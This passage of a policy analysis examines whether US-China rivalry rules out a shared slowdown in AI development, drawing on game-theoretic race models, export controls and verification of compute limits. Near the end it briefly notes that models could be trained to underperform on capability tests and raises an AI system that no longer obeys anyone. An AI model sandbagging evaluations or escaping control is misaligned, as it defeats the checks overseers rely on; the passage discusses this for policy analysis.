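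The 2026 record is good evidence that leaders of rival companies will publicly support a common slowdown, and that they did not arrange one that year. It does not show whether they would have kept to one, because no company stopped first and no rule required them all to stop. It also does not show which obstacle mattered most, because distrust, antitrust law, investors and a government that favoured speed would each have produced much the same result.

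A developer could make its rivals a specific offer to learn more about whether they would slow down too. It could cut the share of compute it uses for capability research by a quarter for three months, let embedded evaluators publish the figure, and promise to extend the cut if its two closest rivals matched it. The setback to its research would be limited. If a rival matched the cut, the others would learn that it was willing to follow. If none did, the reasons they gave would be easier to check than a general statement of support. A rival that blamed antitrust law, for example, could ask the Justice Department whether it would object, and one that doubted the figures could ask to send its own evaluator.

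## Whether rivalry between states rules out a common pace

A U.S. law could bind every American developer, but not Chinese ones. On 8 September 2026, four days before Amodei published his call for restraint, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress (2026), a policy institute, quotes the remark and argues that the administration should try to discuss pacing with China anyway.

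### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed this kind of mistrust in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A state that arms itself for protection alarms its neighbours. They can't be sure it will never use the weapons against them, so they arm too. Jervis thought the problem was worst when attacking is easier than defending and when defensive weapons look the same as offensive ones. Fortresses, for example, cause little alarm because they can't be used to invade another state.

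AI has no clear equivalent of a fortress, which is plainly defensive. A model that finds flaws in a country's own power grid can also find them in a rival's, and the same data centre can run software for hospitals or for planning missile strikes.

Export controls on chips create a similar problem. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei's September essay asked American companies to slow down and Washington not to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China. To an American, the controls make a slowdown feasible by protecting the lead it would use up, but a Chinese official may see them as an attempt to keep China behind while America slows down. Controls also give China a reason to make its own chips, which weakens later controls. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent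 says* (2026), Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it can buy under licence, as it tried to develop its own.

### When the danger drops out of the comparison

One might expect a large enough danger to stop such a race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may not. In Tan's model, two states compete to deploy AGI. Let *W* be the value of a safe AGI, *f* the fraction of that value that goes to the state that comes second, *K* the cost of deploying, *p* the chance of catastrophe and *D* the loss each state suffers in one. The expected payoffs are:

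First state: (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*W* − *pD* − *K*

Second state: (1 − *p*)*fW* − *pD*

The term *pD* appears in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares coming first with coming second. Coming first is better whenever (1 − *p*)(1 − 2*f*)*W* is greater than *K*, however bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose, as an invented example, that *W* is 100, *K* is 10, *D* is 200, *p* is 40 percent and the second state gets nothing. The first state then expects −30 and the second −80. Each would prefer that nobody deployed, but would rather be first than second. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the payoffs would be −110 and −160, and going first would still be better by 50. Tan calls the range of cases in which states deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region". This region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

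Nuclear deterrence works differently from competition in AI development because a state that decides against a first strike can expect to survive. More destructive weapons therefore give it more reason to hold back.

Fear of catastrophe can speed up the race if each state thinks it is the more careful one. If a state in the example puts the risk from its own system at 40 percent and from its rival's at 50 percent, going first is better by 70. Making the catastrophe twice as bad raises that advantage to 90. Tan therefore expects that a serious but survivable AI accident would not slow the race by itself, and could accelerate it.

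The cancellation depends on what the rival would do. Tan compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy now, at the same level of risk. If the rival would also wait, the payoff from deploying now, −30, should be compared with the payoff from joint restraint. By Tan's formula, doubling the time spent on safety research would cut the risk from 40 to 16 percent. A state equally likely to come first or second would then expect a payoff of 5, compared with −55 if either state deployed immediately. Tan acknowledges that an earlier model by researchers at RAND, in which states choose before a race begins, allows stable cooperation when the danger exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan instead assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will keep accelerating.

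### When holding back changes the danger

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state's own restraint reduces the risk. The 15 percent risk of catastrophe applies only if a racing state wins, so a victory by a pausing state is safe. A safe victory has a payoff of 1, and a catastrophe has a payoff of −*C*. One state still wins even if states pause.

The table applies their formulas to two equally strong states that value a rival's safe victory at 0. At the level of technological uncertainty used here, a racing state beats a pausing one 82 percent of the time.

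| *C* | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Pause while the rival races | Both race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Both pause or both race |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the second is a stag hunt. A mutual pause is stable when *C* is above about 1.6, and a state gains by pausing alone when *C* is above about 8.9. In the second row, pausing is worthwhile for a state that sees at least a 20 percent chance its rival will pause.

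A state's own restraint does not change the chance of catastrophe in Tan's model, but it does in Roussel and colleagues' model. There, one state's pause lowers the chance from 15 to 12 percent if the rival races, because the careful state might still win. If the rival also pauses, the chance falls to zero. In both models, a pause achieves little against a rival that is certain to race. The models differ more on whether to assume such a rival.

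Neither model shows that the assumption holds for the United States and China. Roussel and colleagues treat each state as a single actor making one choice, and Tan gives neither state a way to persuade the other to wait. A government that could make its own pause visible, and resume if its rival kept going, would have options that neither model includes.

### What states learn by watching each other

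Knowing a rival's position might not make a state more careful. *Information Hazards in AI Races* finds that rivals may compete less when they discover they are far apart, but may start cutting back on safety to get ahead when they discover they are close.

The model by Armstrong and colleagues illustrates both. When two fully hostile teams know only their own capability, on a scale from 0 to 2, the chance of disaster is the 33 percent given earlier. If they learn that they are 0.8 apart, it falls to 20 percent, because the leader can be fairly careful without losing the lead. If they learn that they are only 0.2 apart, it rises to 80 percent.

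The effect of monitoring also depends on timing. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the early part of a race, when it can confirm that a rival is years from deployment. Near the end, the state that is behind could learn from the same monitoring that its rival is about to deploy, and rush out an unsafe system in response. Tan proposes combining monitoring with a promise to share the benefits. In the example above, neither state would gain by going first if the second received about 42 percent of the value. A state that had just won a decisive advantage would have little reason to keep that promise, so the two would need to arrange the sharing before either was close to winning one.

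### How close China is

Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, which are close behind the leading closed models in recent measurements. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a wider gap in computer security.

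Both figures measure only part of the gap between the countries. American companies have stronger models they have not released, and Chinese companies may too. China is also further behind in chips than in models. Bessent said its chipmaking was "probably many years behind", although he was defending his government's export controls at the time.

How long an American lead would last during an American slowdown depends partly on how Chinese developers make progress. In September, American intelligence agencies accused them of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson rejected the charge and credited China's own technological strength, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. If the charge is largely true, slower American progress would slow China as well.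 If the ministry is right and American development halted, China could close a three-month gap in roughly three months.

### What the two governments have said and agreed

American officials have consistently prioritised keeping their country's lead in AI. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump said the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he acknowledged that the technology had some "bad elements" but said the United States would oppose any "robust regulation" of it (IANS, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026). Three days earlier, his government had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in data centres abroad.

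China's first response to the calls for restraint was hostile. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said fearmongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run newspaper Global Times also dismissed Amodei's essay. But both were responding to a proposal that combined a slowdown with chip controls, so their reactions are weak evidence of how China would answer an offer of equal limits.

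Other Chinese statements are friendlier to international rules, though supporting rules on safety does not commit China to a slower pace. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by a research institute that wants a halt to superintelligence, includes a 2023 Chinese initiative supporting an international AI institution within the United Nations framework. In July 2026 China launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, whose 29 founding members exclude the United States, Britain and the European Union, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026). At the Shenzhen summit, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but also for its wider use in industry.

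The two governments did reach some agreements that autumn. After a September summit in Washington, they announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a further dialogue on AI by November, as Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work.

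An incident channel could stop a false alarm from becoming a war, and it gives officials practice in talking about AI. But none of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. Like the White House Accord between Trump and the American companies, they do not remove the incentive to race. They also do not test Bessent's prediction that China would refuse to pause.

### What an agreement would have to verify

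Tan lists three tools for checking a rival's progress: monitoring built into computing hardware, independent safety audits, and requirements that people be able to understand how a system works. An agreement on pace would require using these tools to answer several different questions.

Inspectors would first have to know how many advanced chips each country controls, including smuggled ones and those its companies rent abroad. Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much electricity, but a state could spread chips across many smaller sites. Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were being used for. As with rival companies, they would have to check the models used internally, including those used by the armed forces.

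A fixed limit on training compute would also weaken over time. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a developer at the limit could, after two years, train a model that would have needed nine times as much compute at the start. To hold capability steady, the two countries would have to cut the limit by two thirds every year or base it on tests of the models. Such tests work only if models perform as well as they can, and a state could train its models to underperform on them.

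Inspectors would not have to catch every violation immediately. If research speed were proportional to compute, a secret site with 5 percent of a country's chips would need five years to do what the whole country now does in three months. A site with half the chips would need only six months. Small sites would probably be faster than this estimate, because doubling the compute doesn't usually double the pace of discovery. Inspectors would also have to find violations sooner if automated research let a small lead grow quickly.

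Inspection can itself cause alarm. A map of a country's data centres would help an enemy bomb them, and an inspector with access to a model might steal it. Monitors that reported only the total computing done, or whether a training run had passed the agreed limit, would reveal less. Both countries would still have to trust the chips and software that produced the reports.

### The fear of a less accountable winner

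Amodei wants a slower pace, but he also warns that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger" to the United States and the world. American leaders face competitive elections, independent courts and a free press, which can expose abuses of power and help reverse them. China's leaders face far weaker checks, and AI could remove much of what remains by automating surveillance and policing. If the winner gained lasting military superiority, other countries might never be able to undo the result. Someone who cares about all of humanity could therefore accept some extra risk of catastrophe to prevent a Chinese lead.

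Roussel and colleagues' formulas can show how strong this fear would have to be for a state to race. On a scale where catastrophe scores 0 and a state's own safe victory scores 100, the table's assumptions imply that the state would keep to a mutual pause if it scored its rival's safe victory above about 61, and would pause alone if it scored it above about 90. A government that gave its rival's victory a score of 40 would race, and it would be reading its incentives correctly. If racing carried a 30 percent risk instead of 15, the threshold for a mutual pause would fall to about 37. At 50 percent, any government that preferred losing to catastrophe would keep to the pause.

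Rivalry between states is a much stronger argument against one country stopping alone for a year than against a limit that binds both the United States and China. Even the 60 to 90 days of waiting in Amodei's proposed law could use up most of a three-month lead, unless Chinese progress slowed too. A verified common limit would not give up the lead in this way, though a state that cheated successfully might still take it. Amodei wants to keep the American advantage, and he also writes that pacing AI globally "will require cooperation with China".

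Accountability also matters only if someone controls the winning system. Elections and courts can restrain a president who misuses AI, but they offer little protection against an AI system that no longer obeys anyone. China's leaders may fear an American victory just as much. If each government gave the other a score of 40, both would race at a 15 percent risk, each believing it was protecting the world from the other.
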